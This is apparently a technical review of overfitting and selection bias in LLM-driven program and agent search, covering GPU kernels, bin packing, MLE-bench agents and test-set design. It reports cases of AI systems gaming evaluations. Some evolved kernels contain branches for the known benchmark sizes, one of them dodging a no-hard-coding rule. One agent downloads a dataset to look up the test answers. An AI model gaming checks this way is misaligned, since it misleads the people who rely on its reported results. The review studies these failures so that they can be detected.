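In the proof-checking example, all three measured configurations multiply two functions together, and the held-out one multiplies three. Opus wrote a fast path for two functions and left all other cases on slower general code. Code can also favor the measured configurations without a separate branch for them. In another task, Opus rewrote a shared multiplication routine to use small lookup tables. The measured configurations use the routine three times per thread, and the kernel ran 2.10 times as fast as the starting kernel. The held-out configuration uses it 15 times, which used up the processor's fastest memory and reduced the speed to 0.34 times that of the starting kernel.

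Gemini's incorrect kernel contained a complete code path for a number system that no measured configuration used. One constant in that path was off by 5 in about 9 billion. The path never ran during the search, so the error did not affect the score until the held-out test. For the bucket task, Gemini assigned each bucket to one worker, which is efficient when points are spread evenly across buckets. In the held-out data, a single bucket receives about 38% of the traffic, so one worker does much of the work while the others wait.

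Gallego calls the last two failures in the table benign. On those held-out configurations, the starting kernel was already limited by how fast the chip can move data, so no better algorithm could have shown a gain.

The four disclosed cases arose because three task descriptions mistakenly named the held-out configuration. Some winning kernels contained a branch written specifically for that configuration, so the held-out test measured that branch. Without these four, 33 of the 53 wins (62%) transferred, including some large speedups. GPT-5.5 sped up the table lookup proof, the task on which Gemini's constant was wrong, by a factor of 46.0 on the measured configurations and 27.2 in the held-out number system.

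To test the effect of disclosure, Gallego ran all three models on the three tasks again, with and without the description of the held-out case. With the description, four winners had a branch for that case, and all four branches disappeared without it. The success rate barely changed, at 7 of 9 with the description and 8 of 9 without. On a task that switches to a different modulus, GPT-5.5's held-out speed fell from 2.31× to 0.68× without the description, which suggests the description had hidden a failure. But the other two models went from failing to succeeding on the same task. With one run per condition, variation between runs could explain much of either change.

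That limitation applies to the whole study, which used one type of chip and ran one search per task and model. If the 53 wins were independent, the 95% interval for the failure rate would be about 20% to 44%. The rate also depends on how different Gallego made the held-out configuration from the measured ones. An LLM assigned the causes, and a second LLM that couldn't see its labels agreed on 15 of 21 cases. When Gallego repeated the Opus search on the proof-checking task, the new winner had no branch for two functions, but it was tuned only for the measured number system and again ran at 0.89× on the held-out case.

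### Held-out cases that an LLM cannot guess

Hiding the held-out case does not prevent tailoring if the case comes from a short public list. In one redacted run, GPT-5.5 wrote branches for a range of standard hash widths, including the hidden one. It tuned all of them, so the 20.8-fold speed-up was real, but another program could have covered only the likely test values. In two grid-simulation tasks, the held-out grids had sides of 192 and 1,536, which exposed kernels that had special branches only for the measured sizes, all powers of two.

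Gallego proves a bound on what such branches can achieve when the scored instances come at random from the distribution of use. Suppose a program names at most L configurations, each branch changes the score on its configuration by at most a, and no configuration has a probability above q. Over n instances, the expected inflation is then at most

2 · a · L · √(q/n).

With 128 branches, 2,048 instances and sizes spread over 100,000 values, this bound is 0.018a. In a simulation with only 128 equally likely values, an attack reached about 0.14a. The bound applies only to branches that name individual values, so it does not cover branches on ranges, such as "more than 500 addresses", or strategies like Gemini's for the buckets, which don't name any values.

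Benchmarks can also differ from real use in ways that no choice of problem size would reveal. In *FASTKERNELS*, Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked five coding agents to speed up kernels from real AI models. Four of the agents made individual kernels 1.6 to 6.6 times as fast on average. But no agent's kernels made complete models more than 1.25 times as fast, averaged across model families, even after the researchers removed the kernels that broke the models. One image-recognition model did run up to 2.2 times as fast. Some of this gap is expected, because a kernel that takes 20% of the running time can become five times as fast and still make the whole model only 1.19 times as fast. Only 22 of 110 attempts to install an agent's winning kernels in a model worked without changes, which is stronger evidence of a mismatch. Common causes of failure were conflicts with the compiler and crashes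 on input shapes that the kernel tests had never produced. These agents did not run an evolutionary search, but they optimised against the same kind of isolated test.

### Bin-packing rules outside their training distribution

FunSearch's bin-packing rule beat best fit, a standard rule that puts each item in the fullest bin with room for it, on separate benchmark datasets. The item sizes in those datasets came from the same uniform distribution as the training instances. To see how LLM-evolved rules perform on other kinds of instance, Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, compared three rules from FunSearch and two from a later system, Evolution of Heuristics (EoH), with five hand-designed rules on 6,064 instances from 12 datasets.

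Best fit came first overall, using 5.85% more bins than the theoretical minimum on average. The FunSearch rule evolved on uniform item sizes came second. Another FunSearch rule, evolved on sizes from a Weibull distribution, which is skewed and common in scheduling problems, came last, using 113% more bins than the minimum. Two evolved rules were the best of the ten on one dataset each, so they had some value as specialized rules.

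The rules did more than memorise their training instances. On Weibull instances with 5,000 items, the rule that came last overall used 0.69% more bins than the minimum, compared with 4.14% for best fit. It had learned a pattern that worked on that distribution but failed badly on others, so testing it on more Weibull instances would not have revealed the problem.

Sim and colleagues also tried to improve the rules by retuning their numerical constants on five instances from the original distribution. Overall results changed by no more than 2.5%, but the second-placed rule lost its advantage over best fit on instances from that distribution. On the largest uniform dataset, its excess rose from 2.47% to 5.16%, slightly worse than best fit's 4.94%. The tuning may have fitted the constants too closely to the five instances, or it may have failed to find constants as good as the original ones.

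The audit covered systems from 2023 and 2024. *EoH-S* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested published rules from several newer ones, including ReEvo, MCTS-AHD and CALM. It also reran some of the search methods on 128 Weibull instances with 200 to 2,000 items and bins of capacity 100. The table shows how far the number of bins used exceeded a lower bound, as a percentage.

| Rule | 200–500 items, capacity 100 | 5,000 items, capacity 200 |
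|---|---|---|
| Best fit | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| EoH, as published | 12.2 | 0.4 |
| ReEvo, as published | 8.8 | 0.7 |
| MCTS-AHD, as published | 9.7 | 0.5 |
| CALM, as published | 8.1 | 0.5 |
| EoH, new search on varied lengths | 6.2 | 1.8 |
| ReEvo, new search on varied lengths | 6.0 | 1.6 |

The newer published rules have a milder form of the older ones' weakness. They are worse than best fit on short instances and much better on long ones. The new searches produced rules that roughly matched best fit on both. The searches may also have differed in other respects, such as the LLM they used, so the choice of training instances is only a likely cause of this difference.

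### Sets of programs and harder instances

If no single program suits every kind of instance, a search can return several. EoH-S (Liu et al.) evolves a set of ten programs and scores the set on each instance by its best member. To choose the ten, it starts with the program that has the best average score, then repeatedly adds the one that most improves the set's score. A program with a poor average can therefore be included if it does well on instances where the others do badly.

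Liu and colleagues compared these sets with the ten best programs from each of three other methods, scored in the same way. For the travelling-salesman problem, they trained on clustered cities and tested on evenly spread ones. With 50 cities, EoH-S's tours were 4.0% longer than those of a strong conventional solver, compared with 7.9% for the best rival set. With 500 cities, more than twice as many as in any training instance, EoH-S's tours were 11.1% longer and the best rival's were 15.7% longer. EoH-S beat the best rival by 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points on four of five standard bin-packing collections and by 4.3 points on the fifth.

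A routing firm could get the travelling-salesman results in practice by running all ten programs and driving the shortest tour. This would take ten times the computation but add no selection bias, because the firm can measure each tour exactly before choosing. In online bin packing, each placement is final, so nobody can try ten rules on the same delivery and keep the best result. The bin-packing scores for sets of rules show what a perfect choice of rule would achieve, and a real system would need to predict that choice.

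A set of programs can also overfit. If it had as many programs as there are training instances, it could contain one tailored to each instance. This kind of overfitting is more limited with ten programs and 128 instances. But the bin-packing and travelling-salesman tests all used different kinds of instances from those in training, so they do not measure how much of the training gain would remain on new instances of the original kind.

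*MOSAIC* (Gungordu, Xiong and Fekri, 2026) changes the instances during the search. Given two programs, an LLM writes a generator of instances on which one does much better than the other. The system sorts these instances into a grid by structure, such as how the cities cluster, and keeps a specialist program for each cell. New programs must beat the specialists on the stored instances. At the end, it uses separate validation instances to pick a small set of complementary programs.

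The searches for travelling-salesman programs used maps of 50 cities. On test maps of 200 cities in four different layouts, the best of five MOSAIC programs gave tours 14.1% longer than optimal with GPT-4o-mini as the LLM, against 15.3% for EoH-S. With GPT-5-nano, the figures were 11.0% and 14.1%. The results were less consistent on the knapsack problem, choosing the most valuable items within a weight limit. With 500 items and GPT-5-nano, the best of three programs fell 0.177% short of optimal, while a simple greedy rule fell only 0.135% short. The best of five programs beat that rule, falling 0.118% short.

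Much of the improvement came from parts of MOSAIC other than the new instances. When Gungordu and colleagues kept the original instances throughout, the average gap on travelling-salesman tests rose from 9.57% to 10.24%. Replacing the grid with an ordinary pool of programs raised the gap to 13.12%. Generated instances do not represent the firm's deliveries, because the search creates them to make programs fail. They can expose a weakness, but a program's average result on them does not estimate its true performance.

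### Shorter code and code inspection

Another approach penalises long programs, on the theory that special cases make programs longer. *On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming* (2026) formally justifies this for genetic programming, an older method that evolves formulas through random changes. In its analysis, a size penalty reduces the number of structures that a generalisation guarantee has to cover. For code of realistic length, such a guarantee still requires far more instances than most searches have.

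A length penalty might still help in practice, but the evidence is not encouraging. In Sim and colleagues' audit, the bin-packing rule that came second is a long list of if-then statements, while the one that came last is a formula of a few lines. In the 5G study, the extra gain vanished even though the system considered code length when choosing which programs to develop further. *Evolutionary Search for Automated Design of Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2026) describes prompts that told LLMs to use at most three input features. The open model gpt-oss-120B kept to this limit, yet programs evolved with Claude generalised better. The models differ in other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the limit. None of these cases compares a search that uses a length penalty with the same search without one.

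Reading the code can reveal tailoring. Gallego recommends a text search for branches that test configuration values, which takes seconds and flags every winner with such an explicit branch. The LLM's explanations can also help. GPT-5.5's explanation of one shortcut included the words "since the benchmark sizes are already known".

However, inspection can flag kernels that generalize. On one hashing task, Opus wrote a separate branch for every permitted setting and tuned them all equally, and its kernel still gained 6% on the held-out configuration. Inspection also misses cases, such as the kernel that fell to 0.34 times its original speed, which had no suspicious branch. Few readers would notice that a constant of about nine billion is off by 5. Rules in the prompt can't replace inspection. The proof-checking task prohibited hard-coding configuration values, and the winning kernel satisfied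 that rule by reading the value at runtime and branching on it.

### Separating chance, tailoring and shift

An evaluator can narrow down why a program disappoints by scoring it on three sets of instances: the validation set, fresh instances from the same source, and instances from a new source. On each set, the evaluator runs both the winner and the starting program and records the winner's gain. The table shows four possible results for the routing firm.

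| Gain on 32 validation maps | Gain on 500 new maps, same city | Gain on 500 maps, another city | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.07 | A general improvement |
| 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.02 | Chance or tailoring to the 32 maps |
| 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.00 | Reliance on features of the first city |
| 0.08 | 0.04 | −0.02 | Both problems |

The drop from the first column to the second is the overstatement. Some drop is normal even for a program fixed in advance. If the difference in quality between the two programs has a standard deviation of 0.05 across maps, the drop has a standard error of 0.009, so a drop below about 0.02 is weak evidence of a problem.

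The size of a larger drop gives some indication of whether it came from chance or tailoring, but it is not conclusive. With the same standard deviation, choosing the best of 100 equally good programs written in advance would overstate the gain by about 0.022 on average, or less if the programs were similar. The drop of 0.06 in the second row is nearly three times that, so adaptive reuse or tailoring probably contributed. The firm can then remove a suspicious branch, or replace an oddly precise constant with a round number, and score the program again. If the validation score falls and the score on new maps does not, the removed content was specific to the 32 maps. If the firm revises the program in response to the new maps, it is using them for selection and needs others for the final test.

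A drop from the second column to the third indicates that the gain depends on the source, which matters only if the firm will use the program elsewhere. The unit used to split the data, such as the day, the depot or the city, determines what counts as a new source. The drop can also be benign, as in Gallego's two cases where the hardware left no room for improvement. A comparison with the optimal routes would show whether there was room in the second city, and so would a new search there. If the new search finds a program that gains 0.08 on separate maps of that city, the first program did not fail for lack of room.

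The 5G decoder fits the second row, since its advantage vanished on new blocks from the same simulator. The Weibull bin-packing rule fits the third. Gallego's kernels have no result for the middle column, because the study went straight from the measured configurations to a new one. Part of the missing result can be inferred from the code. A kernel with a fast path for two functions would stay fast on new inputs with two functions, so it would have passed an ordinary test set drawn from the measured configurations.

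## Selection loss in machine-learning agents and agent designs

Selection loss is the true performance given up by choosing a worse candidate. Measuring it requires testing the losing candidates as well as the winner, which several research groups have done with agents that enter machine-learning competitions.

Researchers usually test machine-learning agents on MLE-bench, a set of 75 past Kaggle competitions. For each competition, an LLM agent receives labelled training data and writes programs that train a model and predict the labels of a hidden test set. The agent normally holds back some of the training data for validation, tries many programs and submits the one with the best validation score. The benchmark then places the submission on the original human leaderboard and reports a medal or a percentile, roughly the share of human entries it beats.

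After a run, researchers can score all the agent's candidates on the test set and pick the best. This is called the oracle's choice, because no real agent could make it. The *oracle gap* is the oracle's result minus the result of the candidate the agent chose. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) reports that oracle choice raised medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points in a study by Toledo and others (2025).

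### What the oracle gap includes

The oracle gap overstates the selection loss because the oracle also benefits from luck, in its case luck on the test set. Call the agent's choice w, the truly best candidate b and the oracle's choice o. The test set has no influence on which programs are w and b, so their test scores T(w) and T(b) are right on average. Averaged over possible test sets, the oracle gap is therefore

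[μ(b) − μ(w)] + [average T(o) − μ(b)].

The first bracket is the selection loss. The second is the oracle's luck, which cannot be negative because T(o) is always at least T(b).

Suppose the routing firm has 100 programs, all with a true quality of 0.85, and 500 test maps. The highest test score will average about 0.861, while the program with the best validation score will average 0.85 on the test maps. The oracle gap is therefore 0.011, even though choosing a different program wouldn't improve the firm's routes. The table, which assumes independent errors, adds the earlier case in which true quality varies between programs as much as scores on 32 validation maps vary by luck.

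| 100 candidates | Test maps | Oracle gap | Selection loss | Oracle's luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good | 32 | 0.044 | 0 | 0.044 |
| Equally good | 500 | 0.011 | 0 | 0.011 |
| Differing in merit | 32 | 0.031 | 0.013 | 0.018 |
| Differing in merit | 500 | 0.014 | 0.013 | 0.001 |

With a large test set, the gap estimates the loss well when candidates differ in quality, but not when they are nearly equal. Measuring performance in medals can magnify the oracle's gain from chance, because a tiny difference in score can move a submission past a medal threshold. Some of the 9 to 13 points that Toledo and others found may therefore be due to chance.

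Splitting the test set would give a lower estimate as well as the upper one. If the oracle chooses a program on one half and the evaluator scores that program on the other, luck no longer inflates its score. But the oracle may then miss the best program, so the score gap between its choice and the agent's understates the selection loss on average. In practice, an agent could not avoid all of the true loss, because that would require knowing every program's true performance.

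### Overfitting or faulty scores

In earlier studies of MLE-bench, agents' test results peaked and then declined as the search went on. Researchers attributed the decline to overfitting. Hambardzumyan and colleagues suspected instead that the scores were unreliable, because the agents had been making their own validation splits and reporting their own results.

Their system, AIRA2, runs eight LLM agents in parallel, which modify and combine programs from a shared pool. Before the search, it splits the labelled data into three fixed parts. The agents receive 80% for training. Another 10% forms a search set, and programs' scores on it determine which ones the agents build on. The last 10% is used only to choose the final program. The agents cannot see the labels of the two smaller sets. A separate process runs each program and returns only its search-set score.

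The researchers compared this with a version in which agents scored their own programs. Both versions used Gemini 3.0 Pro on 30 competitions.

| Hours of search | Percentile, fixed hidden scoring | Percentile, self-reported scores | Medal rate, fixed hidden scoring | Medal rate, self-reported scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9 | 43.4 | 38.9% | 29.7% |
| 24 | 71.8 | 56.8 | 57.8% | 46.5% |
| 72 | 76.0 | 56.3 | 61.1% | 47.5% |

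Fixed hidden scoring improved results by 15.0 percentile points after 24 hours and 19.7 after 72, though the paper's text gives 13.0 and 18.4. With self-reported scores, extending the search from 24 to 72 hours brought no improvement.

To check for overfitting, the researchers also chose the final program by its search-set score, which the search had been optimising. The result was almost the same as with the untouched set, and test performance continued to rise. The remaining oracle gap was about 4 percentile points after 24 hours and slightly less after 72, and part of it comes from luck in the oracle's pick. Overfitting to the search set therefore lowered test performance only slightly at the final choice, while the way agents produced their scores lowered it by 15 to 20 points. Since both final choices came from the same pool, the comparison can't show whether reusing the search set led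 the agents to write worse programs.

Some self-reported scores were wrong. In a competition to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer, one agent's program stored the outcomes as names, but its scoring code expected numbers. As a result, the scoring function returned an error of zero, the best possible value, for any set of predictions. A search that selects programs by this score will keep this program as its best candidate indefinitely.

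Other scores were too high because the agent had drawn an easy validation split. Hambardzumyan and colleagues call this evaluation noise and distinguish it from overfitting, but choosing the highest of many noisy scores still causes selection bias. Separate splits make the bias worse, because programs scored on a common validation set share some luck, which cancels when their scores are compared. If their errors on a common set would have a correlation of 0.75, using separate splits of the same size doubles the noise in the differences between their scores. The experiment changed the splits, the hiding of labels and the scoring process at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from each.

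Hiding the test labels from an agent does not help when the answers are public. On AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 research tasks, AIRA2 beat the best published result on 11, but a manual audit found clean methods in only 6 of those 11. For a set of questions about financial reports, the agent downloaded the original dataset, built a lookup table of the test answers and got a perfect score. An oracle gap would not reveal this, because the test score is inflated too.

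### One long session or many short ones

How an agent organises its work also affects how well it chooses. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, compared several harnesses, the outer programs that call a model and direct its search, with the same model, hardware and time limit. In the simplest harness, one agent worked in a single 24-hour session. The others used a series of sessions of up to six hours, each producing one submission. The table gives average percentiles on 29 competitions with the model GLM 5.2.

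| Arrangement | Agent's choice | Oracle's choice | Oracle gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long session | 69.3 | 71.2 | 1.9 |
| Refine the latest program | 64.7 | 66.9 | 2.2 |
| Refine the best-scoring program | 66.2 | 69.0 | 2.8 |
| Balance high scores and less explored programs | 66.9 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
| Independent sessions | 64.2 | 71.0 | 6.8 |

The independent sessions wrote programs as good as the single session's by the oracle's measure, but the programs chosen from them did 5.1 points worse on the test set (95% interval 1.3 to 9.0). Brilliantov and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that this happened because each independent session designed its own validation split, which made the scores not comparable. The independent programs may also have differed more from one another, giving the oracle more chances to pick one that scored well by luck. If so, the oracle's measure overstated how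 good they were.

Adding agents can widen the gap between the oracle and the chosen program. In 12-hour runs on 14 competitions, using three parallel agents instead of one raised the oracle's percentile from 63.2 to 70.4, but raised the chosen program's only from 58.8 to 59.8. Reporting only oracle results would have overstated how much users benefit from the extra agents.

The researchers also tried to narrow the gap for independent sessions, this time with 12 hours in total.

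| Change | Agent's choice | Oracle's choice | Oracle gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6 | 68.0 | 5.4 |
| Stricter validation instructions | 63.7 | 67.6 | 3.8 |
| Common starting program and validation method | 61.2 | 63.3 | 2.0 |
| Fixed hidden validation set | 61.6 | 66.0 | 4.5 |

The common starting point reduced the gap most, but mainly by lowering the oracle's result, and the chosen programs did not improve. A small oracle gap can therefore mean that the agent chooses well or that it has nothing much better to choose from. The differences between the agents' own choices are all within the margin of error.

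Fixed hidden scoring had a far smaller effect here than in AIRA2. One likely reason is that a wrong score in an independent session can affect only the final choice, while in AIRA2 it also affects which programs other agents build on. The studies also used different models, and GLM 5.2 may have made fewer scoring mistakes.

### Agent designs chosen on 30 questions

A search can also produce the agents themselves. Each candidate is then a scaffold, a program that makes a series of LLM calls and combines the results, and its score is the accuracy of its answers. Running a scaffold is expensive, so validation sets tend to be small. LLMs can also answer the same question differently from one run to the next.

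*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) studied this problem using AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 questions a year. Each scaffold could make up to ten calls to GPT-4.1-nano per question. The validation set was the 2024 competition, with three attempts at each question, or 90 answers in all. The test set was the 2025 competition.

Two evolutionary systems, ADAS and ShinkaEvolve, were compared with independent sampling, in which an LLM writes every scaffold from the same prompt without seeing earlier ones. ADAS made up to 90 scaffold evaluations, ShinkaEvolve about 60 and independent sampling 50. All three methods chose scaffolds that did worse on the test set than a simple majority vote, in which the model answers the same question five or ten times and the most common answer is used.

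From validation to test, the chosen scaffolds lost more than 10 points of accuracy and majority voting lost about 5. The 2025 test questions were probably harder, which would explain the loss for majority voting, since no search had selected it. To see how much of the scaffolds' additional loss was due to luck, Gideoni and colleagues ran them ten times on the original 2024 questions. Accuracy fell even though the questions were the same, so the scaffolds had won partly because the model happened to answer well during the search.

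The paper's noise figures make this plausible. Each question would need more than 60 attempts, by the paper's estimate, to bring the standard deviation of a majority-vote scaffold's accuracy down to 0.5 points. With three attempts, the standard deviation would be at least 2.2 points. If the candidates were about that noisy, the best of 50 equally good scaffolds would score about 5 points too high from random variation in the answers alone.

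A second experiment suggests that the poor results against majority voting, at least for independent sampling, came from failing to choose a good scaffold rather than never writing one. Gideoni and colleagues re-evaluated the top 20% of scaffolds with more attempts, at about half the cost of using that many attempts for every scaffold. The scaffold chosen this way was better and roughly matched a majority vote over ten answers.

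For that choice they ranked scaffolds by the probability that a single run would beat a single run of every rival, instead of by average accuracy. This changes the goal of the selection as well as its noise. A scaffold that usually scores 12% but reaches 100% one time in ten will usually lose to one that always scores 20%, but its average is higher, so someone who cares about average accuracy should still prefer it.

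### Independent sampling at equal budget

Independent sampling avoids adaptive reuse altogether, but a search that relies on it may lose some performance. Gideoni and colleagues compared it with evolutionary systems in three other areas. They also tested a variant that works in rounds, where each prompt contains a few programs drawn at random from those that ran successfully in the previous round. A high score therefore gives a program no advantage until the final choice.

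| Problems | Budget per problem | Rival system | Independent sampling matched or beat rival | Variant with earlier programs matched or beat rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 mathematical bounds | $20 | ShinkaEvolve | 4 | 6 |
| 10 optimisation contests | 50 programs | ShinkaEvolve | 8 | 8 |
| 10 machine-learning competitions | 24 hours | AIDE | 2 | 6 |

Noisy selection cannot explain the results for mathematical bounds, because a computer can check each bound exactly. How researchers formulated these problems mattered more than which search method they used. When Gideoni and colleagues widened the range of functions allowed in one problem, all three methods found the same improved bound. They ran ShinkaEvolve only once on each of these problems, so small differences in the counts are unreliable. For the optimisation contests, they report scores on public test cases, so the scores may be inflated,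 although every method had 50 programs to choose from.

Seeing earlier programs clearly helped in the machine-learning competitions. AIRA2 provides stronger evidence of this from longer runs. Its eight agents reached the 71.8th percentile after 24 hours and the 76.0th after 72 when they built on earlier programs, compared with the 64.0th and 65.2nd when they started afresh after every submission. Both versions chose the final program on the same hidden data. With reliable scores and enough time, the gains from building on earlier programs outweighed any harm from reusing the search set.

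### Agents selected on one benchmark and tested on others

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, had one agent repeatedly rewrite the code of another. The second agent improves programs for machine learning, optimisation contests and LLM scaffolds. While it works, it sees a public score for each program. The agent itself is graded on private data for the same tasks, and the search keeps a rewrite only if its grade is higher than that of the version it would replace.

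Over eight days, the search proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, raising the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. The agents never saw the private data, but the search used those data to choose which agent to keep. The private data are therefore a validation set in the sense used here, and the final grade may be inflated. The researchers tested the agents on four benchmarks that were not used for selection. Higher is better in every column.

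| Agent | ALE-Bench, optimisation contests | MLE-bench | WeatherBench 2, weather forecasting | FML-Bench, machine-learning research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1,536 | 0.678 | 0.262 | 15.0 |
| Best of the first 50 | 1,713 | 0.730 | 0.798 | 19.7 |
| Best of all 100 | 1,790 | 0.722 | 0.793 | 19.9 |
| Human-engineered agent | 1,511 | 0.708 | 0.404 | 19.6 |

Both selected agents beat the starting agent on all four benchmarks by more than twice the standard error of the difference. This is good evidence that the search found real improvements, although the weather benchmark has only one task. The later improvements are less certain, because only the gain on ALE-Bench between the two selected agents is larger than its standard error. The differences on the other three benchmarks could easily be luck. On FML-Bench, the final agent also did not beat the human-engineered agent, which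 was also built by Weco AI, the company behind the study, by more than the margin of error. The external benchmarks show that the gains transferred, but they do not show how inflated the final grade was, because they use different tasks and scales.

About a quarter of the rewrites that the search rejected on the private grade had beaten the incumbent on the public score. Some of these rejections may have been mistakes, since the private grade was noisy too. Several rejected agents were only 0.004 to 0.007 below the incumbent, which is within the variation between runs.

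Srikanth and colleagues also tested whether speed gains in GPU kernels held up outside the test that measured them. They inserted kernels written by the agents into the training code of complete models, in 38 combinations of kernel and model. With the starting agent, 55% of the kernels appeared faster in isolation but then crashed or lost more than half of their speedup. The share was 32% with the final agent and 39% with the human-engineered one, a difference of only three combinations.

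During the search, the agent acquired a rule meant to stop it from choosing programs with lucky scores. The rule lowered each leading program's score according to its distance from the leaders' median. Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule on the external benchmarks and found that it had never changed which program the agent chose, because it left the order of the scores intact. Other rewrites chose the second-best program or overrode near-ties, and at least five such versions failed to raise the grade. These rules relied only on scores the agent already had, whereas re-evaluating the leading AIME scaffolds supplied new evidence about which was better.

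## How to divide the instances

Before the search begins, a team should decide how to use its instances. Suppose the routing firm has 400 maps and divides them into four sets.

| Set | What the LLM receives | What the set guards against | What ends the protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 training maps | The maps and detailed feedback | Any need to show the LLM the other maps | Nothing, because scores here prove little anyway |
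| 60 search maps | Scores only | Programs tailored to the training maps | Each round of feedback weakens it |
| 80 shortlist maps | Nothing | Luck and tailoring built up on the search maps | Resuming the search after seeing these scores |
| 200 test maps | Nothing | Bias from choosing the best of the shortlist | Any later choice that depends on the result |

The search chooses which programs to keep by their scores on the search maps. When the budget runs out, the firm fixes a shortlist of perhaps ten programs with different code. It scores all ten on the shortlist maps and takes the best. It then runs that program and the starting program on the test maps and reports the difference in their scores.

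Scoring the programs again on the shortlist maps removes the luck they had on the search maps, but the winner is still chosen for having the highest of ten scores. Suppose the ten programs are equally good and the quality difference between any two has a standard deviation of 0.05 across maps. The winner's score on 80 maps will then be about 0.006 too high on average, so the firm also needs a test set.

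If the test result disappoints, the firm may change the prompt and search again. The next winner then needs new test maps. A single repeat does little harm, but if the firm ran the whole process ten times without finding a better program and reported the best of the ten test results, that result would show a gain of about 0.004 on average.

Many systems use fewer sets. *VERSE* (2026), which improves an agent's harness, keeps the candidate with the lowest training loss in each round and finally picks the kept candidate with the lowest validation loss. Its analysis shows that if every training loss is within *a* of its true value and every validation loss is within *b*, the final choice is at most 2*a* + 2*b* worse than the best candidate. Sampling theory can bound *b* under suitable conditions, but the analysis has to assume a value for *a*, because the optimiser wrote the candidates after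 reading the training runs.

Candidates competing at one stage need scores from the same set, however many sets there are. Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, found that the selection code in LLM-AutoSciLab, a system that proposes formulas for chemical reaction rates, compared the training scores of some formulas with the validation scores of others. With only ten observations, the code favoured power laws in all seven input variables, which had almost enough adjustable constants to match every training point. When Murphy changed the code to rank all formulas on one validation split, the prediction error fell by a factor of about nine.

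### How many test instances

The test set must be large enough to detect the smallest gain that matters. Because both programs run on the same maps, the calculation uses the standard deviation of the difference between them on each map, σ_d. For a true gain Δ, the required number of maps is

n = (2.80 · σ_d / Δ)².

The factor 2.80 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. A measured gain is significant at the two-sided 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen in 80% of tests, the true gain must be 0.84 standard errors above that threshold. With σ_d = 0.05 and Δ = 0.01, n is (2.80 × 5)², or about 196.

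| True gain | Test maps needed |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 785 |
| 0.01 | 196 |
| 0.02 | 49 |

Halving the gain to be detected quadruples the number of maps needed. By the same formula, 32 maps can reliably detect only gains of about 0.025 or more, and 500 maps can detect gains of about 0.006 or more. With 32 maps, a true gain of 0.01 would reach significance only about 20% of the time. Hu and Tang's 64-item audits had the same weakness.

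Running both programs on the same maps greatly reduces the number of maps needed. If each program ran on its own set, the variation between maps (standard deviation 0.10) would no longer cancel out, and each set would need about 1,570 maps.

Rare failures increase the number of test maps needed. Suppose the new program returns an invalid route on one map in 100 and loses about 0.85 there. This raises σ_d from 0.05 to about 0.098, and detecting the same average gain of 0.01 takes about 760 maps. The firm can estimate σ_d from the shortlist maps before it fixes the size of the test set. Adding test maps until the result becomes significant would bias the test, unless the firm uses a method designed for checking results repeatedly, such as PACE's betting test.

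### More instances or more candidates

Before the test, the firm has to decide how to spend its evaluation budget. *Autonomous Discovery of Wireless Communications Algorithms* (Aït Aoudia, Hoydis and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluation usually takes the largest share of its system's time and computing budget. Simulating each candidate more thoroughly therefore leaves time for fewer generations of the search.

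The earlier formulas for merit and luck describe this trade-off when all candidates exist before scoring. The table assumes a budget of 3,200 runs, each of one program on one map. As before, the standard deviation is 0.0177 for true quality across programs and 0.10 for scores across maps, and errors are independent.

| Candidates | Maps per candidate | Winner's true lead over the average | Luck in the winner's score |
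|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 8 | 0.023 | 0.094 |
| 100 | 32 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| 50 | 64 | 0.032 | 0.016 |
| 25 | 128 | 0.031 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 320 | 0.026 | 0.003 |

Designs with 25 to 100 candidates find about equally good programs, but the part of the chosen program's score that is due to luck varies by a factor of four. The firm should therefore prefer the designs with more maps. If the candidates' errors are correlated, fewer maps are enough to tell the candidates apart, so the best design has more candidates.

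Selecting programs on very few instances passes over good candidates. In *Improving Constraint Models with LLM Agents* (2026), an LLM rewrote the mathematical models that describe a problem to a solver. One method wrote 20 independent versions and chose the one that did best on three training instances, which was often not the best of the 20 on test data. Some of those misses reflect luck in the test results, but three instances are very few for telling 20 candidates apart.

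Scoring in two steps can improve on every row of the table. The firm could score 200 programs on 8 maps each, keep the best 20 and score those on 80 new maps each, again using 3,200 runs. The final winner's true lead would be about 0.039. The first step only has to remove weak programs, so half the runs can be used to score the remaining 20 more precisely.

The screen must be fast and strict enough to save time overall. If it takes a fraction f of the time of a full evaluation and a fraction p of programs pass, it saves a fraction 1 − f − p of the time needed to evaluate every program in full. *Revisiting Learning to Delegate* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for vehicle-routing rules in which the screen gave each program 60 seconds per instance and the full evaluation gave it 120 seconds. Of 149 screened programs, 65 went on to the full evaluation, so the screen saved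 only about 6% of the running time.

A short time limit also favours programs that improve quickly at first over those that end up better. Using fewer instances at the full time limit avoids this problem but makes the screen noisier. Wang and colleagues passed any program that scored at most 0.05 percentage points below the incumbent, which left some room for noise. They also ran the full evaluation from scratch with a different random seed. This removed luck in the solver's random choices but not in the instances, which stayed the same.

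### What to keep together when splitting

The firm should put all maps from the same day on the same side of the split. A random split treats each map as separate evidence, even though two maps from the same morning may share most of their addresses. A program tailored to one will then do well on the other, so if one is used for training and the other for testing, the test will not detect the tailoring.

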